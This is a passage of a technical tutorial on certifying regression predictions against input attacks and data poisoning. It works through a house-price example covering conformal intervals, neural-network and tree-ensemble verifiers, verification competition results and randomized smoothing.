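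If a share q of houses is in the seaside town, the town feature has second and fourth moments both equal to q, so the condition requires C² to be at least 1/q. The theorem applies only when η is below a fixed constant divided by C², so η must be below that constant times q. This limit rightly excludes an attacker who could overwrite every sale in the town, because no algorithm could then learn the town's prices from the remaining sales.

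Klivans and colleagues prove that a meaningful bound requires some assumption about the distribution. They also show that, under the fourth-moment condition, no method can improve on the √η rate by more than a constant factor. At η = 0.01, √η is 0.1, so corrupting 1% of the data can have an effect on the order of 10%, ignoring constants. Conditions on higher moments improve the rate. With k moments instead of four, √η becomes η^(1 − 2/k), which approaches η as k grows.

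They start from the same search over models and subsets that TRIM attempts. They replace this intractable problem with a convex one that can be solved in polynomial time, and the sum-of-squares proof guarantees that the error bound still holds. A polynomial-time method can still be impractical. With the fourth-moment condition, the sample size in their proof grows at least as fast as d⁴ for d features, and for the 275 features of the house data, d⁴ is about 5.7 billion.

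Hammoudeh and Lowd cite this result twice, once among pointwise guarantees that make strong distributional assumptions and once among average guarantees that make no distributional assumptions. The theorem bounds an average and assumes something about the distribution, so neither description fits it. Whether a guarantee is average or pointwise is therefore separate from how much it assumes about the data.

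### Average error when every input is under attack

An attacker may leave the training data alone and alter the inputs instead. For a linear model, the worst attack of size r adds r‖w‖* to each absolute error, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. Squaring the result and averaging over the dataset gives an exact formula for the mean squared error under the worst attack:

MSE + 2r‖w‖* · MAE + r²‖w‖*²

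MSE and MAE are the mean squared and mean absolute errors on unaltered inputs. The linear model missed the prices of the five houses by $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $35,000 and $60,000. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the MSE is 1,070 and the MAE is 26. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 adds 25 to each error, so the mean squared error under attack is 1,070 + 2 × 25 × 26 + 25² = 2,995. The root mean squared error rises from about $33,000 to about $55,000.

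This average can rank models differently from certified accuracy. At r = 0.1 and a tolerance of $50,000, the linear model has no certified predictions on these houses, while the constant prediction of $320,000 has two out of five. But the linear model has the lower mean squared error under attack, at 6,170 compared with 11,380 for the constant. The constant misses two houses by $140,000 and $180,000, which raises its average error, but these misses count the same as any other failure in certified accuracy.

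*Adversarial training* chooses the weights that minimise the average worst-case error on the training data. For linear regression, that means minimising the formula above. The problem is convex, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* notes that it can be written as a quadratic program. The second and third terms penalise large weights, so training against attacks resembles regularisation. The penalty involves the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks, as in lasso, and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks, as in ridge regression.

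The resemblance to ridge regression is not exact. Suppose there are two training houses and one feature, which is 1 for the first house and −1 for the second, and their prices relative to the average are also 1 and −1. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the worst-case error on each house is (1 − w) + rw, or 1 − (1 − r)w. If r is below 1, the best weight is 1, the same as without an attacker. If r is above 1, the best weight is 0, so the model ignores the feature. In ridge regression with a penalty of λw², the best weight is 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ rises.

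The middle term of the formula also makes adversarial training easier to tune than lasso. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) points out that setting lasso's penalty with guarantees requires knowing the variance of the noise. In adversarial training, the MAE multiplies the norm of the weights, so the penalty adjusts to the size of the errors. Multiplying all prices and weights by ten multiplies every term by 100, so the same r remains appropriate. Lasso's penalty would grow only tenfold, and the user would have to retune it.

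A low average on the training data does not by itself guarantee a low average on new houses. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) derives the rate at which prediction error falls for a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It starts from the similarity between adversarial training and lasso, whose prediction error is known to fall at the minimax rate, the best rate any method can guarantee in the worst case.

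No comparable formula exists for neural networks, so adversarial training searches for damaging inputs instead. The resulting average error is therefore only a lower estimate of the true average under attack.

### Conformal prediction intervals

A different kind of average guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which an interval around the prediction contains the true value. *Conformal prediction* produces such intervals for any model, however inaccurate. The owner keeps some past sales out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose the model's absolute errors on nine calibration houses, in thousands of dollars, are 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 55, and the owner wants 80% coverage. The eighth smallest error is 30, so the interval for a new house is the prediction plus or minus $30,000, or $290,000 to $350,000 for the house with a predicted price of $320,000.

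The calculation works because the new house's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten errors. It falls in one of the first eight places with probability 8/10, and the interval then contains the sale price. With n calibration cases and a target of 90%, the owner would use the error ranked 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, provided the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition fails if the market has risen since the calibration sales.

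Although each house gets its own interval, the 80% is an average over new houses and over possible calibration sets. With only nine calibration houses, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 2,000 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is less than one point. Even with more calibration data, coverage is still an average over houses. If a tenth of all houses are in the seaside town, intervals with exactly 90% coverage could miss the price of every house there.

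### Intervals that allow for attacks

An attacker who alters the input breaks exchangeability, because nobody altered the calibration cases in the same way. Suppose an ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 raises the predicted price of our house from $320,000 to $345,000. The interval moves with the prediction and now runs from $315,000 to $375,000, so it no longer contains the sale price of $300,000.

With this linear model, the attack can move any prediction by at most $25,000, so widening the interval by that amount on each side restores the guarantee. The new interval runs from $290,000 to $400,000 and contains the sale price. Other models need another way to bound the effect of the attack.

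Gendler and colleagues proposed the first widely used method, which *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes and extends. Conformal prediction gives each candidate answer a *score* for how badly it fits the model's output, and accepts answers whose score is below a threshold. In the house example, the score is the absolute error and the threshold is 30. Gendler and colleagues average the score over Gaussian noise in the input, then apply the inverse of the normal distribution function. An ℓ2 attack of size r can change this new score by at most r/σ, where σ is the noise level, so raising the threshold by r/σ compensates for the attack.

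In practice, the average over the noise must be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and the original guarantee did not account for the error in that estimate. The 2024 paper corrected this by adding further safety margins. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that the corrected method was valid but often useless. On three image datasets, its basic version accepted every possible label for every image. Transforming the scores as an additional step made the prediction sets smaller, but their size then varied widely with the data used to fit the transformation.

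Jeary and colleagues avoid noise altogether and extend the approach to regression. They use a *verifier*, a program that computes lower and upper limits on a neural network's output over all inputs within r of a given one. Their regression intervals start from two networks, one trained to predict a low quantile of the target and the other a high quantile, so that the interval can be wider for houses that are harder to price. Calibration then moves both ends by a common amount, q. An attack can be taken into account at either of two stages:

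- At prediction time, the verifier finds the lowest value of the low quantile and the highest value of the high quantile within r of the received input. The interval extends from the first value minus q to the second plus q. The clean input lies within r of the received one, so this interval contains the one that the clean input would have produced.
- At calibration time, the verifier finds an upper limit on the worst score that an attack could cause on each calibration case. Using these larger scores gives a larger q, which then applies to every new input without further verification.

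The first option requires running the verifier for every prediction, but the user can change r from one input to the next. The second takes less computation per prediction, but changing r requires a new calibration.

### Coverage and width in a regression experiment

Jeary and colleagues tested both options on simulations in which several agents move around a plane. The networks had to predict quantiles of the total reward over five time steps from the starting positions. The researchers used 1,000 starting positions for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and attacked the test inputs under the ℓ∞ norm with a standard one-step method. In one task, two cooperating agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent. The results there, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, were as follows:

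| Attack size r | Ordinary intervals: coverage (width) | Verified at prediction: coverage (width) | Verified at calibration: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% (0.480) | 92.8% (0.605) | 91.0% (0.534) |
| 0.02 | 83.4% (0.484) | 95.1% (0.673) | 92.3% (0.606) |
| 0.04 | 74.5% (0.490) | 98.5% (0.855) | 96.6% (0.806) |

The ordinary intervals hardly change in width as the attack grows, so a user couldn't tell from the width that their coverage has fallen. Both robust versions stay above 90%, the target that Jeary and colleagues set in their image experiments. At the largest attack, the robust intervals are 74% and 64% wider than the ordinary ones. The increase in width depends on the task. In another simulation, where an opponent pushes a single agent away from a landmark, the intervals at r = 0.04 were only about 22% wider.

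Coverage of 98.5% means that the intervals were wider than this attack required, probably because the verifier's limits are not exact and a one-step attack does not always find the worst δ. The theorem covers every attack of size r, so some of the extra width protects against attacks that the experiment did not try. Jeary and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized networks, and warn that for large ones, exact verification takes too long and faster methods give limits too loose to be useful.

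Two papers look for limits that are tighter or need less computation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) returns to random noise and builds on a theorem that can allow for an altered input at either prediction time or calibration time, as the method of Jeary and colleagues can. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses adding adversarial training to conformal prediction to make the model itself harder to attack.

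### Poisoned calibration data and chosen cases

An attacker who alters the calibration data can make the intervals too narrow. With the nine calibration houses, replacing the two largest errors, 30 and 55, with zeros lowers the eighth smallest error from 30 to 18. An owner who expects at most one replacement can use the ninth smallest error instead of the eighth. One replacement can shift the ranking by only one place, so the ninth smallest error in the altered list is at least as large as the eighth in the genuine one. With the original nine errors, this precaution widens the interval from ±$30,000 to ±$55,000. To allow for two replacements, the owner would need the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so no finite interval would be safe.

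None of these methods protects against an attacker who chooses *which* house to submit. Robust conformal prediction allows for the worst δ for each input, but it assumes that the clean case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Somebody who submits only houses from the seaside town, with every feature reported truthfully, can get intervals that are nearly always wrong. The verifier's limits on the network's output avoid this weakness because they hold for the particular input it examined, wherever that input came from.

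## Bounding a prediction from the model's internal structure

A verifier can bound the output for one input because it has access to the model's parameters. For a linear model, the largest shift over a ball of radius r is r times the dual norm of the weights. A neural network alternates linear steps with nonlinear functions, and Anderson and colleagues note that finding its exact worst output over a ball is NP-hard. The running time of every known exact algorithm can therefore increase sharply as the network grows. Most methods instead compute an interval that is guaranteed to contain every output the attacker can cause but may be wider than necessary. If this interval stays within the tolerance, the prediction is certified.

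### A network with two neurons

Suppose the house-price model is now a small network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the features and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)
- f(x) = 1.8 + 2h₁ − 2h₂

Here x₁ is floor area and x₂ is distance from the station. For our house at (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.1, so the prediction is again 3.2, or $320,000.

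The attacker can move each feature by up to 0.1. Everywhere in this box of possible inputs, the output rises with floor area and falls with distance, so its minimum and maximum are at two corners, 2.6 at (0.5, 0.5) and 3.8 at (0.7, 0.3). The true range is therefore $260,000 to $380,000, and we can judge each method against it. In a large network, we can't find the true range this way.

### Lipschitz constants

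A *global Lipschitz constant* is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If a model has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of size r can move any prediction by at most Lr. This shift stays within the tolerance ε if r is at most ε/L, so ε/L is a certified radius for every input.

In our network, the slopes of f depend on which neurons are active. The slopes are (2, −4) when both h₁ and h₂ are active, (4, −2) when only h₁ is, (−2, −2) when only h₂ is, and zero when neither is. Under ℓ∞, the largest shift per unit of r is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is at most 6, so L = 6. A tolerance of $30,000, or 0.3 in the units of f, gives a certified radius of 0.3/6 = 0.05.

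This calculation checked every combination of active neurons, and the number of combinations can double with each extra neuron. A faster method bounds how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplies the bounds. If each feature moves by at most r, the first sum moves by at most 3r and the second by at most 2r. ReLU never enlarges a change, so no neuron's output moves by more than 3r. The last layer can multiply that by at most 2 + 2 = 4. The overall bound is therefore 3 × 4 = 12, twice the true constant, and the certified radius falls to 0.025.

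The product is too large because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. It allows both neurons to move by 3r in opposite directions, although h₂ can move by at most 2r. Also, h₁ moves furthest when the features change in opposite directions, while h₂ moves furthest when they change in the same direction. These overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers makes the bound 50% too large, the product is too large by a factor of about 58.

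A *local Lipschitz constant* only has to satisfy the inequality for inputs within some distance R of x, so it can be much smaller than the global one. For a small, remote house at (0.1, 0.5), both neurons are inactive throughout the box of radius 0.1, and the model returns $180,000 for every input in it. The local constant there is zero, compared with a global constant of 6. Because the local constant doesn't apply outside the box, the certified radius is the smaller of R and ε/L. For this house it is 0.1, even though ε/L is unbounded.

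Anderson and colleagues cite work that derives bounds and estimates of Lipschitz constants. Only an upper bound can support a certificate, because an estimate from sampled points may be smaller than the true constant.

### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* follows the whole box through the network and records the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. For our house it runs as follows:

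1. The features lie in x₁ ∈ [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ ∈ [0.3, 0.5].
2. The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 runs from −0.1 to 0.3.
3. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends gives h₁ ∈ [0.5, 1.1] and h₂ ∈ [0, 0.3].
4. The output is lowest when h₁ is low and h₂ is high, at 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 2.2. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1.8 + 2.2 − 0 = 4.0.

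The result, $220,000 to $400,000, contains the true range but is 50% wider. The lower end combines h₁ = 0.5, which requires a floor area of 0.5, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires a floor area of 0.7, and no house has both. The calculation allows this combination because by step 4 it has only two separate intervals, which don't record that the neurons share their inputs.

The method's advantage is speed, since it takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. Developers can repeat it throughout training, as Anderson and colleagues describe, so that the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

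### Linear relaxation

The CROWN family of methods keeps track of the shared inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general form, which computes two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Everywhere in the ball, one function lies below the network's output and the other lies above it. The method handles linear layers exactly and approximates only the nonlinear functions.

In our box, the sum inside h₁ is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The sum inside h₂, which we can call z, runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and ReLU has a kink at zero. The method replaces the kinked curve with two straight lines:

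- Above it, the line joining its endpoints, so that h₂ ≤ 0.75z + 0.075.
- Below it, a line through zero, so that h₂ ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1 (here α is the slope of a line, as in the name of the α-CROWN method, and not a trimming fraction).

Since f subtracts 2h₂, the upper line gives a lower limit on the price. Substituting it gives f(x) ≥ 3.0 + 2.5x₁ − 3.5x₂, which is at least 2.5 anywhere in the box. The upper limit depends on the lower line's slope. A slope of 0 gives f(x) ≤ 1.8 + 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 4.0 in the box, and a slope of 1 gives f(x) ≤ 3.6 + 2x₁ − 4x₂, which is at most 3.8. α-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for slopes that give tighter limits. Every slope it tries gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time.

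The last step applies the linear-model formula to the lower function. This function equals 3.1 at our house and its absolute slopes add up to 6, so its minimum over the box is 3.1 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.5.

Replacing each neuron's curve separately limits how tight such bounds can be. Anderson and colleagues describe semidefinite programs that certify many more predictions on small image networks, but the programs take too much computation to use on large networks.

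### Branch-and-bound

The remaining error comes from the kink in h₂, and splitting the problem there removes it. If z is at most zero, h₂ is zero and f(x) = 1.8 + 4x₁ − 2x₂, which runs from 3.0 to 3.6 over that part of the box. If z is at least zero, h₂ equals z and f(x) = 3.6 + 2x₁ − 4x₂, which runs from 2.6 to 3.8. Together they give the exact range:

| Method | Certified range |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | $200,000 to $440,000 |
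| Interval bound propagation | $220,000 to $400,000 |
| Linear relaxation | $250,000 to $380,000 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | $260,000 to $380,000 |

*Branch-and-bound* repeats this process. It computes a bound, splits one uncertain neuron into its two cases if the bound is too loose, and continues with the cases that remain undecided. Linear relaxation alone certifies our house at a tolerance of $70,000, while a tolerance of $60,000 needs one split. In the worst case, each uncertain neuron doubles the number of cases, so 30 uncertain neurons could produce over a billion.

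A verifier can also split the input box, because relaxations get tighter as the box shrinks. This works best when there are few features. Either way, given enough time, branch-and-bound on a ReLU network ends with a proof or with a *counterexample*, an actual input that breaks the limit.

### The output range of a tree ensemble

A decision tree sends each input through a series of threshold tests to a leaf, which holds the predicted number. The tree's exact output range over a box of inputs runs from the lowest to the highest value among the leaves that inputs in the box can reach. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that verifying one tree takes time proportional to its size.

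Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, and then the problem becomes NP-complete. Suppose a model adds up two trees, both of which test floor area:

- Tree A returns 2.0 if the area is below 0.65, and 2.3 otherwise.
- Tree B returns 1.4 if the area is below 0.55, and 1.2 otherwise.

The model predicts 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 for our house. Adding the highest leaf of each tree gives an upper limit of 3.7, but no house can reach it because those two leaves require a floor area that is both at least 0.65 and below 0.55. The highest output that a real input can produce is 2.3 + 1.2 = 3.5. An exact method has to find the combination of compatible leaves with the highest sum, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

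Chen and colleagues build a graph with one point per leaf and connect leaves whose regions overlap. An input can reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when every pair in the set is connected. Their algorithm merges trees in groups to tighten the bound, and was hundreds of times faster than mixed-integer programming on ten datasets.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) proposes VERITAS, an algorithm that builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. In the example, starting with 2.3 from tree A allows at most 1.2 from tree B, for a score of 3.5. Starting with 2.0 allows at most 1.4, for a score of 3.4. VERITAS therefore extends the first combination and finds the exact maximum of 3.5.

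These scores are never lower than the highest output a combination can reach, so a user who stops the search early still has a valid upper limit. A variant of the search quickly finds real inputs with high outputs, and the true maximum lies between the highest of these outputs and the upper limit. The same search finds the minimum.

Devos and colleagues tested VERITAS on two regression datasets, California housing and Allstate insurance claims, with gradient-boosted models of 25 to 500 trees and depths of 3 to 8. They posed 2,160 random problems per dataset and allowed 30 seconds for each on a desktop processor. In more than 95% of cases, the lower limit was at least half the upper limit. The gap can still be wide, since the true maximum might be $200,000 when the upper limit is $400,000. But many of these problems left nearly every leaf reachable, whereas restricting the inputs to a small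 ball around one house excludes most leaves.

The search also reveals how fragile a regressor can be. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees to predict a YouTube video's view count from the words in its title and description. VERITAS found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge", an ℓ0 attack of size three, raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

Verification time also depends on the type of ensemble. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) checked whether predicted probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. Random forests passed within fractions of a second, but for gradient boosting on data with many features, the fast bounds were too loose and the exact method was too slow. A forest averages its trees, so if every leaf value is between 0 and 1, the average is too. Boosting adds corrections, so incompatible combinations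 of leaves affect the bounds more.

### Neural networks with numerical outputs

An annual competition tests neural-network verifiers on common hardware. Each case states an input region and a condition on the output, and a tool must prove the condition or find a counterexample before time runs out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of seven tools. Several benchmarks limit a numerical output, and α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and won the competition, did as follows on four of them:

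| What the network predicts | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Quantities in computer systems, such as a record's position in a database | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000–68 million | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Settings for an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |

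Some of the aircraft cases change 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40%. Five other tools also settled all 62 cases. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, an average of just under six minutes per case.

Proofs of the database cases bound a prediction's error, not just how much the prediction can change, because each case specifies an interval of inputs and the interval that contains the correct outputs. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, a web page that collects results, lists 1,581 seconds for α,β-CROWN on the 194 properties in this benchmark, which would be about eight seconds each if the figure is a total. A newer method, Clip-and-Verify, reduces this to 1,166 seconds.

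These results are yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how narrow a range the tools could have certified. A user can find that by repeating the question with different limits. If a verifier can prove that our house's predicted price stays within $80,000 of the original prediction but not within $40,000, the user can try $60,000 next, and each attempt halves the gap between the two limits. Searching over r in the same way gives a certified radius for a fixed tolerance.

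### Whether these methods scale

Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that randomized smoothing made it possible to certify models for ImageNet photographs, which other methods couldn't handle. That comparison is now out of date. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and proved 17 of them. However, 18 cases is a small sample, and the attacks in them ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values.

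On two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the same tool settled just 62.5% of 200 cases. Its developers made this benchmark difficult by removing cases that a simple linear relaxation could prove or a standard attack could break. Even so, a network 1,800 times smaller was harder for the tool, which shows that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many nonlinear steps remain uncertain within the ball, how loose the bounds on them are, and how many inputs the attacker can change. The image-distance networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools settled every case on them.

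So the criticism holds for large transformers and large radii, but is much weaker for the small networks and tree ensembles that people often use to predict prices or doses from a table of features. Tools also keep improving. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. A deliberately simple entry that tries an attack and then linear relaxation, without branching, came ninth.

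### What a verifier takes for granted

None of these methods assumes anything about how the data were generated, but the verifier needs every parameter of the model and must support each operation in it. Ladner and colleagues describe large differences in what verifiers support: α,β-CROWN handles sigmoid and trigonometric functions, recurrent networks and transformers, while Bright, another 2026 entrant, is limited to fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. The certificate takes the trained parameters as given, so it offers no protection against poisoning, and retraining the model invalidates it.

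The user must also trust the verifier's code. In one 2025 benchmark, all 50 conditions were false because each had a hidden counterexample, but CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a condition on one machine but not on another. In regression, a user can allow for such small differences by certifying a slightly tighter tolerance than required.

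Some tools give up certainty to handle larger networks. NNV, for example, includes a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported that the condition being checked held in 190 of 200 image-classification cases, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29, so their results must have conflicted in at least 19.

A bank that buys price estimates from another company usually can't run any of these tools, because it can query the model but can't see its parameters. The seller could run the verifier itself and send a certified range with each estimate. Otherwise the bank needs a method such as randomized smoothing, which requires only the model's outputs.

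## Certifying the median of predictions on noisy inputs

A bank that can only query a house-price model can still certify price estimates by randomized smoothing, which combines the model's predictions on many noisy copies of each house's features. An attacker who alters the features shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If the shift is small relative to the noise, the old and new distributions largely overlap, which limits how much the combined prediction can change.

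*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact limit for classifiers, improving on looser guarantees from earlier work. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended randomized smoothing to regression by returning the median of the noisy predictions.

### How much a shift can change a probability

Let e be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Let S be any set of inputs, such as those for which the model predicts at most $300,000, and suppose that x + e falls in S with probability p. The attacker then moves x by δ, of ℓ2 length r. The new probability of falling in S has a lower limit, which follows in four steps:

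1. Compare how likely each noisy input v is after the move and before it. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities is exp(δ·(v − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), which depends only on how far v lies from x in the direction of the attack.
2. The worst S has probability p before the move and as little as possible after it, so it consists of the inputs with the lowest ratios. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Any other set with probability p replaces some of these inputs with others that have higher ratios, and so keeps more of its probability. The worst S is therefore a half-space, containing every input whose distance in the direction of the attack is below some cutoff.
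3. Before the move, that distance is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The cutoff is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.
4. After the move, the mean is r, so the probability of falling below the same cutoff is Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − r)/σ).

This gives the Gaussian shift bound:

probability after the move ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

When r = σ, a probability of 90% can fall no lower than 61%. Applying the bound to the inputs outside S gives an upper limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Neither limit depends on the number of features or the form of the model. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a model's S could be the half-space, which meets the bound exactly.

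### From probabilities to percentiles

Suppose 84.1% of the noisy predictions at x are at most $445,000, and r = σ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1, the bound says that at least Φ(1 − 1) = 50% of the noisy predictions at x + δ are also at most $445,000. The median there can't exceed $445,000. The same argument from below uses the 15.9th percentile. In general, the median at any input within r of x lies between two percentiles of the noisy predictions at x, namely Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ):

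| r/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 97.7 |

Chiang and colleagues prove the result for any percentile, not just the median. A user with a tolerance in mind can look for the largest r at which both percentiles stay within it.

For the linear house-price model with weights (3, −4), the certificate is exact. With r = σ = 0.25, the noisy predictions for our house are Gaussian with mean 3.2 and standard deviation 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles are one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the certified interval is $195,000 to $445,000. The dual-norm formula gives the same worst shift, 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The choice of σ doesn't affect the interval here, because doubling σ doubles the standard deviation of the predictions but puts the required percentiles half as many standard deviations from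 the median.

### Reading the percentiles from a finite sample

For most models, nobody can calculate the percentiles exactly, so the user estimates them from predictions on n noisy copies of the input. The 84th of 100 sorted predictions falls below the true 84.1st percentile about half the time, so it isn't a safe upper limit. The user takes a higher prediction from the list instead.

Let h be the true percentile, with level p (here 0.841). The qth smallest prediction is at least h whenever fewer than q of the predictions fall below h. Each noisy copy falls below h with probability at most p, independently of the others, so the chance of success is at least the binomial sum

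Σ (from i = 0 to q − 1) of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The user picks the smallest q for which this sum reaches the desired confidence. (Chiang and colleagues print the sum from 1 to q, which is off by one. With thousands of samples, this changes the answer by a single place in the list.)

With 100 samples and 99.9% confidence, q is 95. By symmetry, the lower limit is the 6th smallest prediction, and both limits hold together with at least 99.8% confidence. With 10,000 samples, the upper limit is about the 85.3rd percentile of the sample, much closer to the 84.1st.

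The sample size also limits the radius. With 100 samples, even the largest prediction is a valid upper limit at 99.9% confidence only if r is at most 1.5σ, and 10,000 samples raise this maximum to only 3.2σ. Cohen and colleagues find the same slow growth for classifiers, where certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

The 99.8% is a probability over the noise drawn for one house, so the guarantee is still pointwise. Unlike a conformal interval, it doesn't depend on how the houses were sampled. But a bank that certifies 10,000 valuations this way may expect up to 20 invalid certificates. The certificate also applies to the exact median, whereas the customer receives the median of a sample, which has its own sampling error.

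### Steps, plateaus and extreme outputs

Suppose a decision tree predicts a price of $200,000 for a house if its floor area is below 0.5 and $400,000 otherwise, and again r = σ = 0.25. For a house with an area of 0.76, 14.9% of the noisy copies fall below 0.5. Both percentiles are $400,000, so the certified interval is a single price. For a house with an area of 0.74, the share is 16.9%, which brings the 15.9th percentile down to $200,000 and makes the interval $200,000 wide. The interval has to be this wide, because an attacker who reduces the area to 0.49 puts most of the noisy copies below 0.5 and lowers the median to $200,000.

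The interval can also be wide when no attack would change the median. Suppose a model's only feature is a house's position along a coast road, and it predicts $400,000 for positions between 0.3 and 0.9 and $200,000 everywhere else. For a house at 0.6, 23% of the noisy copies fall outside the expensive stretch, so the certified interval runs from $200,000 to $400,000. Yet if the attacker moves the house by the full 0.25, 57% of the noisy copies remain inside the stretch, and the median is still $400,000. The interval is wide because the certificate has to cover any model with the same distribution of noisy predictions at x, including one whose low prices all lie on the side the attacker moves towards.

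Averaging the noisy predictions would give the house on the coast road a price of $354,000, which the model never predicts for any house. The median of an odd number of predictions is always one of them. The shift bound can also certify the mean, but only if the user knows a range that contains every output:

| Known range of outputs | Certified interval for the mean | Certified interval for the median |
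|---|---|---|
| $200,000 to $400,000 | $279,000 to $392,000 | $200,000 to $400,000 |
| $0 to $1 million | $85,000 to $734,000 | $200,000 to $400,000 |
| Unlimited | None | $200,000 to $400,000 |

The mean does better in the first row, where the range is as narrow as possible. It fails in the last row because an attack can make rare outputs more common. With r = σ, an attack can raise the probability of an event from 0.1% to 1.8%. If the model predicts $10 million in those cases, their contribution to the mean rises from $10,000 to about $183,000, and larger predictions would increase it without limit. The median depends only on how many predictions are extreme, not on their size.

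A certificate for the mean does not need a known range if something else, such as the variance of the outputs, limits the extremes. Trimmed means are a compromise between the mean and the median. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) note in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* that trimmed means become the median as the trimming fraction α approaches one half.

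### The first large test

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and label them. Each box has four coordinates, so a detector is a regressor with many outputs. The researchers certified each coordinate separately and treated the label as a fifth number that had to stay the same.

The number and order of the boxes a detector returns can vary. If the first box surrounds a dog in one noisy copy and a car in the next, the median of their coordinates is meaningless. The researchers therefore grouped the boxes by label and by region of the image, then sorted each group by position. They also ran a denoising network on every noisy copy, because they hadn't trained the detectors on noisy images. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the detector together count as the base model.

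The test used all 5,000 test images in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with r = 0.36 and σ = 0.25. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack of this size could change 1,000 colour values by about 3 levels out of 255 each. The required percentiles were the 7.5th and 92.5th, and each limit came from 2,000 noisy copies with 99.999% confidence.

A box counted as certifiably correct if its label couldn't change and if even the worst box within the certified limits had an overlap of at least one half with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The certificate therefore measures deviation from the truth.

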